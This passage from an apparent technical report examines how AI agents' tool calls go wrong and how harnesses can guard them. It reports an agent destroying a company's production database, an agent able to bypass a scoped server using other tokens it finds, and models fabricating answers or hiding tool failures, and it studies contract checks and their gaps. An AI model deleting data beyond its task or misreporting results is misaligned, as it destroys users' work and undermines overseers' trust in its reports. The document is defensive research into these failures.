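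Training on results like these makes a model more dependable. After reinforcement learning on different tasks, Qwen3.8-27B left the hotel booking alone in all 20 runs, and the number of tasks it solved every time rose from 38 to 107. But it still failed each of the other 400 tasks at least once, which is too often to rely only on the model when a mistake can't be undone.

### What the remedies would have done, and their costs

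**Narrow credentials** would have stopped the call at Railway's API if PocketOS's token had been able to change domains and do nothing else. A token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume, because managing a company's domains probably requires access to production. After the incident, customers were still asking for scoped keys in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*.

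Narrow tokens take extra work. Somebody has to predict which operations each job needs, create and renew more tokens, and repair jobs that fail because a token is too narrow. A broad token is tempting because it avoids all of this.

Railway also offers a Model Context Protocol server, where users sign in through a browser and choose which projects an agent may reach. Its tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. An agent that can run shell commands can still bypass the server with any other token it finds, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

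Confirmation would have worked only through a channel the agent could not use. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or e-mail. A typed name is poor protection on an API, since an agent can supply it as easily as the volume's identifier. E-mail approval is safe only if the agent cannot read the inbox.

Requiring confirmation also interferes with automation. Companies run scripts that test and release software without anyone present, and Abdelwahab points out that these rely on the API to act as soon as it accepts a token. A script that deletes a temporary database at night would have to wait until someone was available to confirm the deletion.

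Approval fatigue is another drawback. In the ThinkingBox tests, GPT-5.4 made an average of 3.9 calls per attempt that looked like they would change data. If each one needed approval, 100 tasks would produce about 390 requests, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless changes is likely to approve a harmful one. Microsoft recommends human approval only for changes that are hard to reverse, but it has not measured how much this helps.

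Railway chose **delayed deletion** as its remedy. Its API now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. Railway does not have to judge the caller's intentions, and scripts can continue without waiting for a person. With this delay, PocketOS would have had an interruption but kept its data. In egartei5's *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, a customer who had accidentally deleted a database service still had the data, and Railway had e-mailed the administrator a link to cancel the deletion.

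However, the owner has to notice within 48 hours. If a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon and nobody uses it at weekends, it could be gone by Monday. The provider must also keep storing data that customers want to remove, sometimes for legal reasons.

A delay also changes the operation's postcondition, because a successful reply now means that Railway has scheduled the deletion, not that the data is gone. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user reports that the API returned "true" while the volume remained and Railway kept charging for it. The cause may be an unrelated fault, but a program that reads only the reply cannot distinguish a scheduled deletion from a failed one.

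Separate backups protect against mistaken deletions, damaged disks and provider failures. They require storage and regular practice in restoring them, and they don't include changes made since the last copy. With a nightly backup, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings instead of three months. The backups also need their own credential, because an agent with a token for the whole account might be able to delete backups anywhere in that account.

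## ToolGate: contracts enforced around every tool call

Railway's API deleted PocketOS's volume after checking only part of what a safe deletion requires. One way to prevent such failures is to give every tool an explicit contract and have the harness enforce it. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests a precondition before a tool runs and a postcondition before the agent can use the result. They also switched off each test in turn to measure its effect.

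### A store of verified facts

An ordinary agent keeps everything in the model's context, where verified results are mixed with guesses and failed attempts. ToolGate adds a separate store of facts, each with a key, a value and a type, such as the key "location" with the text value "New York". The system first fills the store with what it extracts from the user's request. After that, only tool results that have passed a check can change it.

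Each tool t has a contract in Hoare's notation:

{P} t {Q}

P is a condition on the store alone, and Q is a condition on the store and the tool's result together. ToolGate's harness checks both because neither the model nor the tool is assumed to be reliable.

The model does not pick a tool by name. It describes what it needs, a search program finds ten candidates, and a small language model ranks them. ToolGate then removes every candidate whose precondition is false and rescales the scores of the others:

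p(t) = rank(t) · 1[P holds for t] / Σ rank(t′) · 1[P holds for t′]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false, and the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose three tools have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the store lacks a fact that the first tool needs. The first tool's probability becomes 0, and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

### A weather question with two tools

The formula describes a random choice among the remaining tools, but the algorithm in the paper's appendix tries them in ranked order:

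```
store  = facts from the user's request
failed = {}
repeat, up to a limit:
    if the model gives an answer: return it
    for each tool in the ranked candidates, except those in failed:
        if P(store) is false: skip this tool
        arguments = generate_arguments(tool, store)
        result = run(tool, arguments)
        if Q(store, result) is true:
            add result to store and go back to the model
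        else:
            add tool to failed
    if no tool succeeded: stop and report failure
```

Liu and colleagues run ToolGate on the question "What's the weather like in New York today?" The store begins with the question, the location and the date.

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| P: the store contains a location | True | True |
| Result | 72 degrees, sunny | 72 degrees, sunny, humidity 65%, wind, air pressure |
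| Q: the result has a temperature, a condition and a humidity | False, no humidity | True |
| Consequence | ToolGate discards the result and drops the tool | ToolGate adds the result to the store |

The model then answers that it is sunny and 72 degrees. The first result was correct and had already answered the question, but the contract rejected it because it lacked a detail the user had not asked for. Here the rejection led to one extra call. If no other tool had passed, the run would have failed.

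### What each check contributed

MCP-Universe is a benchmark in which agents work with real MCP servers. Liu and colleagues used 45 of its tasks on navigation, 33 on managing code repositories and 40 on financial analysis. The table shows the success rates with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Version of ToolGate | Navigation | Repositories | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 35.5% | 45.5% | 90.0% | 57.0% |
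| Without P | 31.0% | 41.5% | 85.0% | 52.5% |
| Without Q | 25.5% | 33.5% | 79.6% | 46.2% |
| Without either | 19.5% | 26.8% | 66.5% | 37.6% |

The best competing method, ToolChain\*, averaged 51.5%. Removing Q from ToolGate lowered its score by 10.8 points, compared with 4.5 for removing P. The order was the same with the open model DeepSeek V3.2, and for both models' completion rates on ToolBench, a larger test set built on public web services.

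The two checks catch some of the same errors. Adding P gains 8.6 points in a system with neither check, but only 4.5 in one that already has Q. For example, P might block a call with an invented identifier. Without P, the same call might return an empty result, which Q would reject.

ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls on MCP-Universe, for these reasons:

| Check | Reason for rejection | Share of all calls |
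|---|---|---|
| P | Invented value or identifier | 8.4% |
| P | Wrong form | 5.1% |
| P | A necessary earlier step is missing | 4.1% |
| Q | Empty result | 6.3% |
| Q | Result does not fit the requirement | 3.7% |
| Q | Result conflicts with the store | 1.8% |

P rejected more calls than Q (17.6% against 11.8%) but contributed less to success, probably because many calls with a false precondition would return an error anyway, and the model would then try something else. StateMirror likewise saved coding agents some steps by blocking faulty calls, but the agents didn't solve more tasks. When a tool instead returns an empty list with a status code for success, the model gets no warning that the call failed. Q makes this failure visible, which is a good argument for checking results as well as calls.

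The size of the effect is less certain. In the algorithm, a failed Q also makes ToolGate try the next tool, so the 10.8 points probably reflect both the check and the second attempt. On MCP-Universe, removing P loses about five of 118 tasks, and removing Q loses about 13. Some percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks. For example, 66.5% of 40 tasks is 26.6. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, but Liu and colleagues mention no repeats.

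Contracts can exclude invalid steps without improving the plan as a whole. For ToolBench's second measure, the win rate, language models judge whether a solution is better than a baseline's. On one group of multi-tool tasks, DeepSeek's win rate was 81.3% with both of ToolGate's checks, 82.8% without P and 88.8% with ToolChain\*. ToolGate still completed more of those tasks than ToolChain\*, 85.3% against 81.0%.

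### Gaps in the published algorithm

Invented values and wrong form, both errors in a call's arguments, make up 13.5 of the 17.6 points that Liu and colleagues count under P. But the published algorithm tests P before the arguments exist. For the image tool from earlier, P could confirm that the store contains an image_id, but not that the call will use it. Unless the program contains a second check that the paper leaves out, the table and the algorithm contradict each other. Letting P depend on the arguments too, and testing it after they are generated, would fix this.

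The algorithm also drops a tool for the rest of the run after one failed postcondition, even if bad arguments or a brief outage caused the failure. But the prompt encourages the model to retry the same tool with different parameters.

Moving on to another tool is also risky if the first call has already taken effect. Suppose a booking tool reserves a room and returns a confirmation without a required field. ToolGate discards the confirmation and calls the next booking tool, which may reserve a second room. Trying the next tool is safe if the first one only reads data. Otherwise, the harness should first find out whether the call took effect.

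Liu and colleagues also prove that every run of ToolGate is safe if its contracts are sound. They define a step as safe if an accepted result satisfies Q and ToolGate updates the store accordingly. ToolGate accepts a result only if it satisfies Q, so most of the theorem follows from the definitions. The theorem guarantees that every result in the store has passed its contract, but not that the contract checked for the right thing.

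### Calls that a contract wrongly rejects

Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected calls and results were sound. The higher success rates show that the checks did more good than harm overall, but a few bad contracts could still have done more harm than good.

This happened in a test reported in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which did count wrong rejections. The test used four small programs, called gates, written for a simulated airline's customer service agent. Each gate reads the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second test with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. One gate, which blocks cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, was right in all 161 of its rejections and produced nearly all of the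 gain, while another was right only 5% of the time.

The airline test also shows that a precondition can help more than it did in ToolGate when the tools don't enforce the rules themselves. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids, and without gates, 78% of the failures produced no tool error. In a retail test where the tools enforced their own rules, the gates added little.

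### Inferring contracts from documents and traces

ToolBench contains more than 16,000 web services, too many for anyone to write each contract by hand. Liu and colleagues extracted tool descriptions from the documentation, but do not report how accurate the resulting contracts were. Tool descriptions are often wrong or incomplete. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave a wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 did not describe what a tool returns. A program that infers contracts from such text could copy the wrong meaning into P and would have little to base Q on.

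*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) therefore added execution traces, which record earlier calls and the state before and after each one. Language models used this evidence to infer a contract for each tool, stating which facts it requires, which facts it produces and how risky it is. A filter then used the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needed next.

A wrong contract can make such a filter fail in two ways. **Over-filtering** hides a tool the agent needs, and **under-filtering** shows tools that are irrelevant or premature. Suppose the documentation of a calendar search mentions only that it returns a list of events, so the inferred contract includes only a list as the output. The tool for changing an event requires an event identifier, and the filter hides this tool because no other tool seems to produce one. A trace shows that the identifier is available after a search,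 and the contract can be corrected.

When Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the contracts from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of 283 steps, a wrong one in 8.1% and none in 7.8%. With traces, the filter showed the right tool every time. Averaged over several models, the preconditions inferred from documentation were almost perfect, with an F1 score of 1.00, but the effects scored only 0.77. Writing Q, the check that mattered more in ToolGate, requires knowing the effects.

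Four models then attempted 102 tasks with a set of 100 tools:

| Tools shown at each step | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| One, chosen by hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| One, chosen by inferred contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The inferred contracts did nearly as well as the hand-written ones, but under easy conditions. All 100 tools were synthetic, the benchmark only simulated their execution, and Babu and Iyer had fixed the list of possible facts in advance. Most of the traces came from correct solutions to benchmark tasks, so the contracts were probably tested on workflows the models had learned them from. Successful traces also contain little information about preconditions, because they include no calls that failed when a precondition was unmet. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools, such as those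 that send, delete or share data.

### Contracts that go out of date

Even a correct contract becomes wrong if the tool changes and nobody updates the contract. It then gives the same false assurance as CrowdStrike's validator.

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) ties each contract to a version of the interface that an operator has approved. The contract contains a hash of the file that describes the interface. At start-up, the program recomputes the hash and marks the contract invalid if the file has changed. For each call, it runs up to ten checks, including checks of the version, the tool's name, the caller's permissions, the schema and the declared side effects. It then decides whether to allow the call, add a warning, request a human review or block the call, but the harness has to carry out the decision.

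Gupta tested the program on 35 faulty calls and 10 sound ones. It flagged all the faulty calls and blocked none of the sound ones. A schema check alone found eight of the faults. The average check took 0.18 milliseconds. These results show that the checks work as designed, but they are weak evidence of how the program would perform in real use. The faults closely match the categories it checks, and ten sound calls are too few to estimate how often it would block sound calls by mistake. None of the 35 faults involved a changed interface file, so switching off the hash check made no difference. In a separate test, the program detected an edited file only after a restart.

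A hash of the description also can't reveal a change in the code behind it. Gupta gives the example of a tool that is still described as read-only after its server has begun to write records. *ProbeID* (2026) reports such hidden changes in practice. The researchers sent the same calls to tools on 16 MCP servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools changed their behaviour, although every server still reported the same version. Repeating known calls and comparing the answers can expose such a change, at least for tools that are safe to call repeatedly.

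Changes to the interface itself are easier to notice. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested harmless changes, such as renamed parameters and outdated examples in descriptions. A validator could detect 20 of the 22 resulting failures on one test set and all 45 on another.

The text the model reads can also stop matching the rule the harness enforces. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a framework for scientific agents that generates the text and the rule from a single source, so they always match. This does not ensure that the tool's own code matches them.

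A tool can change after the model writes a call but before the server runs it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) points out that a call may still fit the schema but have a different effect under a new release of the tool. An MCP client and server agree on a protocol version at the start, but not on a release of the tool. A contract would also have to record the tool's release, and the harness would have to check that it still matches just before sending the call.

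### Tools that never did what they declare

Some contracts are wrong from the start because the tool never matched its description. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked 34 tools that change data in four agent benchmarks. They wrote contracts based on the tools' declared behavior, compared them with the code, and confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grading program. In AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark, they eventually covered all 25 tools that change data, and at least five did not behave as declared. This rate applies only to AgentDojo, because the audit of the other benchmarks partly started from known defects.

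Three of the defects show what a contract can and cannot do about such a tool:

| Benchmark and tool | What the tool declares | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, refuel_data | Adds mobile data only to an active phone line | Also adds data to suspended lines and bills the customer |
| AgentDojo, cancel_calendar_event | Cancelled events no longer appear in the calendar | Marks the event as cancelled but still lists it |
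| MedAgentBench, changes to health records | The change was "executed successfully" | Changes nothing |

In the first case, a programmer had commented out the status check. A harness with a precondition based on the description would have blocked the call, even though the tool no longer did. Only a postcondition that lists the events again after the cancellation would catch the second defect.

By design, MedAgentBench does not carry out changes. Its paper explains this, but the agent never sees the explanation. The benchmark's grader also treats the success message as evidence that the change happened. A postcondition that checked only for this message would have the same flaw and would add a false fact to ToolGate's store. For a tool that changes data, the postcondition should read the record back to confirm the change.

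Bellibatlu and colleagues found most of the defects by reading code. They also built a program that tests each tool's contract by calling the tool with generated inputs, but it found only one defect that nobody had suspected. When they planted 51 faults in real tools, the program detected 11. In 29 of its 33 confirmed misses, the contract covered the fault but no test call exposed it, so a tool that passes may still break its contract. The program also wrongly flagged two of five harmless cases. In one, it set a reservation's baggage to the number it already had and, because nothing changed, reported that the tool ignored the argument.

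Writing the contracts was more reliable than testing them. Two sets of AI agents wrote contracts for the same tools, and their verdicts agreed in 98 of 99 comparisons on tools new to the second set. But both sets used models from the same family, so they may have made the same misreadings.

### A proof with every call

ToolGate's conditions have to be simple enough for a program to evaluate during the call. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to supply a mathematical proof with each call. A program called the Airlock isolates the agent, controls its tools and runs a call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is usually easy even though finding it can be hard, so the Airlock can check it without relying on the agent or the model that found it.

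The contract has clauses that must hold at all times, such as a spending limit. It also has a model of each tool, written D(i, s, s′), which means that a call with input i in state s may lead to state s′. The agent must prove that the model allows at least one state s′ and that every state it allows satisfies the clauses. To add a precondition Pre to a tool, one changes its model:

D_Pre(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

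If Pre is false, the new model allows no state. The agent then cannot prove that the model allows at least one state, so the Airlock rejects the call. Unlike P in ToolGate's published algorithm, Pre depends on the input i, so it can test the arguments.

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. The payment tool's precondition is that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. Once the agency's agent proves this, the Airlock pays without asking the family again.

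A clause also requires every booked hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, which both parties choose when they sign. The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove the clause would hold. It requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. The Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent books it for €900, within the €2,000 budget. The Airlock blocks the first booking without having to detect the conflict of interest.

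Before the contract starts, the Airlock checks a certificate containing the evidence for the guarantee's assumptions. Among other things, the certificate must show that the contract can begin only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and that the Airlock's own actions between calls keep them satisfied. Part of this can be proved mathematically, but other parts, such as how a booking service behaves, need outside evidence. The parties agree who is responsible if an assumption turns out to be false.

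The proofs concern recorded facts, not the hotels. For them to protect the family, the tool models must include everything that can happen during a call, such as an extra fee, and the records must remain true. If the hotel confirms the booking on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, "the hotel confirmed the booking on Monday" is still true, but "the room is reserved" is not. The clauses must also be enough to protect what the family cares about. A recorded 8 means only that the language model gave the hotel an 8, perhaps because the hotel had written its description to impress such a model. And if the booking tool reported success without booking anything, as MedAgentBench's tool does with health records, the agent could prove that the trip was complete and collect the fee for rooms that nobody had reserved.

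Ciliberto and colleagues formalised the framework and checked its proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, but they have not yet tested how well agents work under it. An agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot make even a harmless call, so the researchers recommend that future tests report completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations.

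## When a tool returns a wrong result without an error

A correct call to a working tool can still return a wrong answer. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must find the store with the highest revenue. The source table lists $450,000 for Store B, but the tool reports success and returns a result that attaches this amount to Store A. If the agent then looks up Store A's manager and sends a bonus, both calls succeed, and the mistake passes through three steps without producing an error.

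In 2026, several research groups deliberately created such failures by changing a tool's result before it reached the model. Models detected some kinds of wrong result much more easily than others, and often used a result even after questioning it.

### Results that are visibly unusable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, define a valid result relative to the user's question q. If z is what the tool returns, then

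V_q(z) = 1 if z holds sound data that can answer q, and 0 if it does not.

A customer's address is a valid result for a question about where the customer lives, but not for one about the customer's balance. When a result z is not valid for question q, written V_q(z) = 0, the failure is signalled if the tool returns an error status and unsignalled if it returns a success status.

The benchmark by Sethi and colleagues has 1,024 questions about fictional bank accounts, warehouses, patients and similar records. The model had to call a tool, and every result was unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the result did not support or a false reason for not answering. For example, if the tool returned "#Zx!!" as a balance, answering "$4,182.30" or claiming to have no access to balances would be dishonest, while reporting that the value was unreadable would be honest.

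The table gives the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions within the tool's declared purpose. The prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0% |
| Text cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
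| Outdated or unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | Success | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 45.3% |

Overall, the unsignalled failures led to dishonest responses in 18.8% of cases, and the signalled ones never did. The model did worst when unusable text appeared where the answer should have been. Some of these responses repeated that text as if it were the balance, much as Ariane 5's main computer treated a diagnostic pattern as flight data. A user would probably notice that "[REDACTED]" is not a balance, so the highest rate overstates how many people such answers would deceive.

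Gemini 2.5 Flash is not the only model with this problem, though it is old by now and newer models may do better. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that 6–26% of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently stating something it had made up, usually because it had accepted the faulty data when it first read it.

Sethi and colleagues examined nine agent frameworks and found that none of their standard prompts covered tool failures. The researchers added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer, with a list of what counts as a failure. This lowered the rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the result that didn't name the failed state lowered the rate only to 6.5%. When the status line was added to the standard prompts of three frameworks, between 3.6% and 6.1% of responses were still dishonest.

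The status line is also useful to the harness, which can find the word "FAILED" with a simple text search. However, every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the instruction makes a model reject good data. The instruction also wouldn't help with the two stores, because nothing in that result looks like a failure.

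### How often agents notice a plausible wrong value

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. A program between the agent and its tools injected one fault per run, usually early in the task. It could report a timeout, remove a tool, reject an argument as unknown, or return a wrong value. It made wrong values by changing a number by 20–60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. The files, bookings and accounts themselves stayed correct.

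Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then judged from the agent's reaction whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also compared each run's final state with that of a fault-free run by the same model.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
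| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of runs overall, and the rates for the three kinds of error were within half a point of each other. The error message seems to matter more than the kind of fault.

Even 58.8% is too generous a figure for wrong values, because agents also saw a problem in 26.8% of sound results. Some of their correct alarms were therefore probably luck. If agents raise false alarms equally often whether or not there is a fault, the share d that they really recognise follows from

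0.588 = 0.268 + (1 − 0.268) × d

which gives d ≈ 0.44. This is only a rough correction. The judging model agreed with a human on 86% of the runs that both had coded, and an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as not noticing.

Without a fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the 60.4% recovery rate after a wrong value is within the normal variation between runs. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

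Wrong values can still be harmful. Kraishan compared the state of the files and accounts, but not what the agent told the user. If a tool returns the wrong fuel level and the agent passes it on to the user, the run counts as recovered because the state of the car is unchanged. The fault also occurred only once, so an agent that repeated the call got the right value.

Kraishan's sample included three pairs of models, each pair from the same family, with one model trained to reason before acting and one not. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered about as often as the others. Most of the difference came from one pair, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general.

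### Models that abandon correct answers

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models would use a tool's wrong result over their own correct answer. The tasks were factual questions with web search, summaries with a sub-agent (a second model that reads documents for the first), and arithmetic with a tool that runs code. The adoption rate is how often a wrong value that reached the agent appeared in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

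| Tool | Plausible error | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A different but believable answer | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | One false main claim in a summary | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | Numbers up to twice or down to half as large, half of them with the wrong sign | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate for search is partly reasonable, because people use search engines to learn things they don't know, and a model's knowledge may be out of date. But models also changed correct answers about facts that can't go out of date. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results.

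Some models accept wrong tool results even for arithmetic they can do themselves. GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and the open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b solved 85–94% of the problems by themselves, but when the code tool returned a wrong number, they abandoned 49.1–60.2% of their correct answers. Other models did this much less often, with Gemini 3.7 Flash abandoning 7.1% of its correct answers and Muse Glimmer 4.7%.

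Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6), but only with web search and on 90 questions. These models gave up 33.3–40.0% of their correct answers, a smaller share than the average for the 14 models.

Comparing models of different sizes within a family shows where size helps:

| Larger and smaller model | Adoption: search | Adoption: sub-agent | Adoption: code |
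|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B and 12B | 66.0%, 78.9% | 22.5%, 61.4% | 20.4%, 21.0% |
| gpt-oss, 120B and 20B | 77.2%, 81.4% | 28.6%, 54.9% | 58.0%, 54.6% |
| Qwen3, 235B and 30B | 75.7%, 81.9% | 38.6%, 42.2% | 37.9%, 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, mini and nano | 72.0%, 83.4% | 23.9%, 40.5% | 48.8%, 60.4% |

The larger model in each pair did better with search and sub-agents, sometimes by a wide margin. With code, the larger Gemma model had almost no advantage, and the larger gpt-oss model did slightly worse than the smaller one. A larger model is therefore not a reliable substitute for a check.

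The models detected some of the errors. They replaced a correct answer with the tool's wrong number 51% of the time when the number had the right sign, but only 16% of the time when it had the wrong sign. Two Qwen models that write out their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the arithmetic runs in which they adopted the wrong number, and they wrote down the correct number in 64–73% of those runs. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a wrong value included a warning to the user about it.

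In arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message. Part of this gap may be because the prompt told the models to use the tool. Even so, the models could usually find the right answer themselves but deferred to the tool.

### From one wrong result to a wrong task

A simple calculation illustrates what missed faults mean for a long task. Suppose each call has a probability f of returning a wrong result, the agent catches a share d of them, and the task takes n calls. If every call is independent of the others, the chance of at least one unnoticed fault is

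1 − (1 − f(1 − d))ⁿ

If an agent makes 20 calls with a hypothetical fault rate of 2%, the chance that it misses at least one fault is 3.4% when it catches 91.3% of faults, the rate Kraishan measured for explicit errors. The chance rises to 15.3% when it catches 58.8%, the rate for plausible wrong values, and to about 20% at the corrected rate of 44%.

In this illustration, false alarms would far outnumber faults. The 20 calls would return 0.4 wrong results on average, but an agent that flags 26.8% of good results would raise about five false alarms. Only around 4% of its alarms would concern a real fault. A harness that stopped the agent at every alarm would prevent it from finishing most tasks.

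Real faults are rarely independent. For example, the program that wrote the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file used the wrong unit every time. If faults last for a whole task, they might affect 2% of tasks, compared with 33% when each call can fail separately. But every result in an affected task may be wrong, and repeating a call seems to confirm the error.

The formula also counts a fault as harmless once the agent has noticed it, but the written reasoning of the Qwen models contradicts this. Kraishan found that, among faults of the same kind, agents were somewhat more likely to recover from those they noticed, but the link was no longer clear after also accounting for which model was used.

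How far an unnoticed error spreads depends on whether later steps use it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* describes an experiment that put one wrong but well-formed argument into an agent's first call. Where that call passed validation, the agents gave wrong answers on 186 of the 277 tasks (67.1%) that they had otherwise answered correctly. The tool worked properly in these runs, but on the wrong argument. In over half of all cases that failed only with the altered argument, the agent never repeated the call with the right one.

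Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. The models solved over 98% of the tasks when the results were correct, but only 20–26% when both the lookup and the calculation returned wrong values.

Errors can also change how the model behaves afterwards. According to *PruneTIR* (2026), as failed tool calls accumulate in their context, models stop reflecting and verifying and jump to a conclusion. The detection rate d would then fall during a task. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), however, Fan, Tan and colleagues derived that distortion grows only in proportion to the number of calls, and they found the same pattern in three small, older models. They recommend returning to the original information about every nine steps, which works only if that information is correct and the agent can still reach it.

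### Prompting the model to check

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Kraishan added a line telling two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it.

Yang and colleagues had more success, but at a price. When they told models to compare search results with their own knowledge, adoption of wrong answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%. Accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%, because the models now distrusted some good results. Even if every avoided error became a right answer, the instruction would pay off only if about 30% of results were wrong:

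3.3 / (3.3 + 7.8) ≈ 0.30

An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the adoption of wrong results less, to 70.0%, but did not change accuracy when the tool's results were correct. This instruction is the better choice for a search tool that is usually right.

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) made checking a separate step. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems, altered one tool result per run, and compared four policies.

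| Policy | Procedure | Haiku correct | Sonnet correct | Good results distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | No check | 72.4% | 81.5% | Not applicable |
| B1 | After the first answer, the program always asks the model to check its work and submit again | 100% | 100% | 1 of 31 for each model |
| B2 | The model may consult a fresh copy of itself that has not seen its reasoning | 79.3% | 80.0% | None |
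| B3 | The model may test the result with a different operation | 79.3% | 84.6% | None |

In one problem, Haiku had to integrate 4x² from 1 to 3. The correct answer is 104/3, but the tool returned 156/5. Under B0, Haiku submitted the wrong value. Under B1, it first submitted 156/5 too, but when the program prompted it to check, it evaluated (4/3)x³ at both limits, got 36 − 4/3 = 104/3 and corrected its answer. Under B2, it submitted 156/5 without consulting the reviewer.

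Optional checks failed mainly because the models rarely used them. The models called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs with a wrong result and the other verifier in 19 of 55. The final answer was correct in 25 of those 26 runs. But the models may have called the verifiers mostly when an error was easy to see, so requiring their use might not work as well.

The experiment's setup also partly explains B1's perfect score. The tool was wrong only once per run, and in 11 of 55 runs under B1 the model got the true value by repeating the call. The problems were easy enough for the models to solve without a tool, but a model cannot use reflection to work out a customer's balance that is stored in a database.

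False distrust did little harm here, because neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. But one case in 31 is weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly be as high as 17%. Even at 3.2%, cases of false distrust can outnumber wrong results. In 1,000 tasks, 20 of which contained a wrong result, B1 would produce about 31 cases of false distrust. That is acceptable if the model only recalculates a sum, but less so if a person has to answer a question each time.

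### When the check returns the same error

Tao and Yin built ToxicBench to test what happens if the check is unreliable too. In its tasks, an agent analyses small tables of sales, stock or clinical data. A program alters what the tool returns but leaves the tables intact, so the correct answer is still available there. In 118 tasks, the altered results lowered a GPT model's success rate by 26–39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework.

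Tao and Yin then tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with a single attempt and with three two-attempt procedures. When only the first suitable result was wrong, the single attempt succeeded in 89% of tasks. Adding a second attempt that started afresh, with no instruction to check anything, raised this to 100%. A second attempt that reviewed the first answer reached 90%, or 97% with a checklist of units, labels and similar points. Two attempts took 34–40 seconds, compared with 17 for one.

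The plain retry did so well because the tool had stopped returning wrong results by the time the agent retried. Scoring errors may also explain part of its lead over the review. On a subset of 20 tasks, the automatic scorer gave the review 80%, but human evaluators gave it 100%, the same as the retry. The experiment therefore shows that studies of verification need a plain retry as a control, but it doesn't show that reviewing is worse than retrying.

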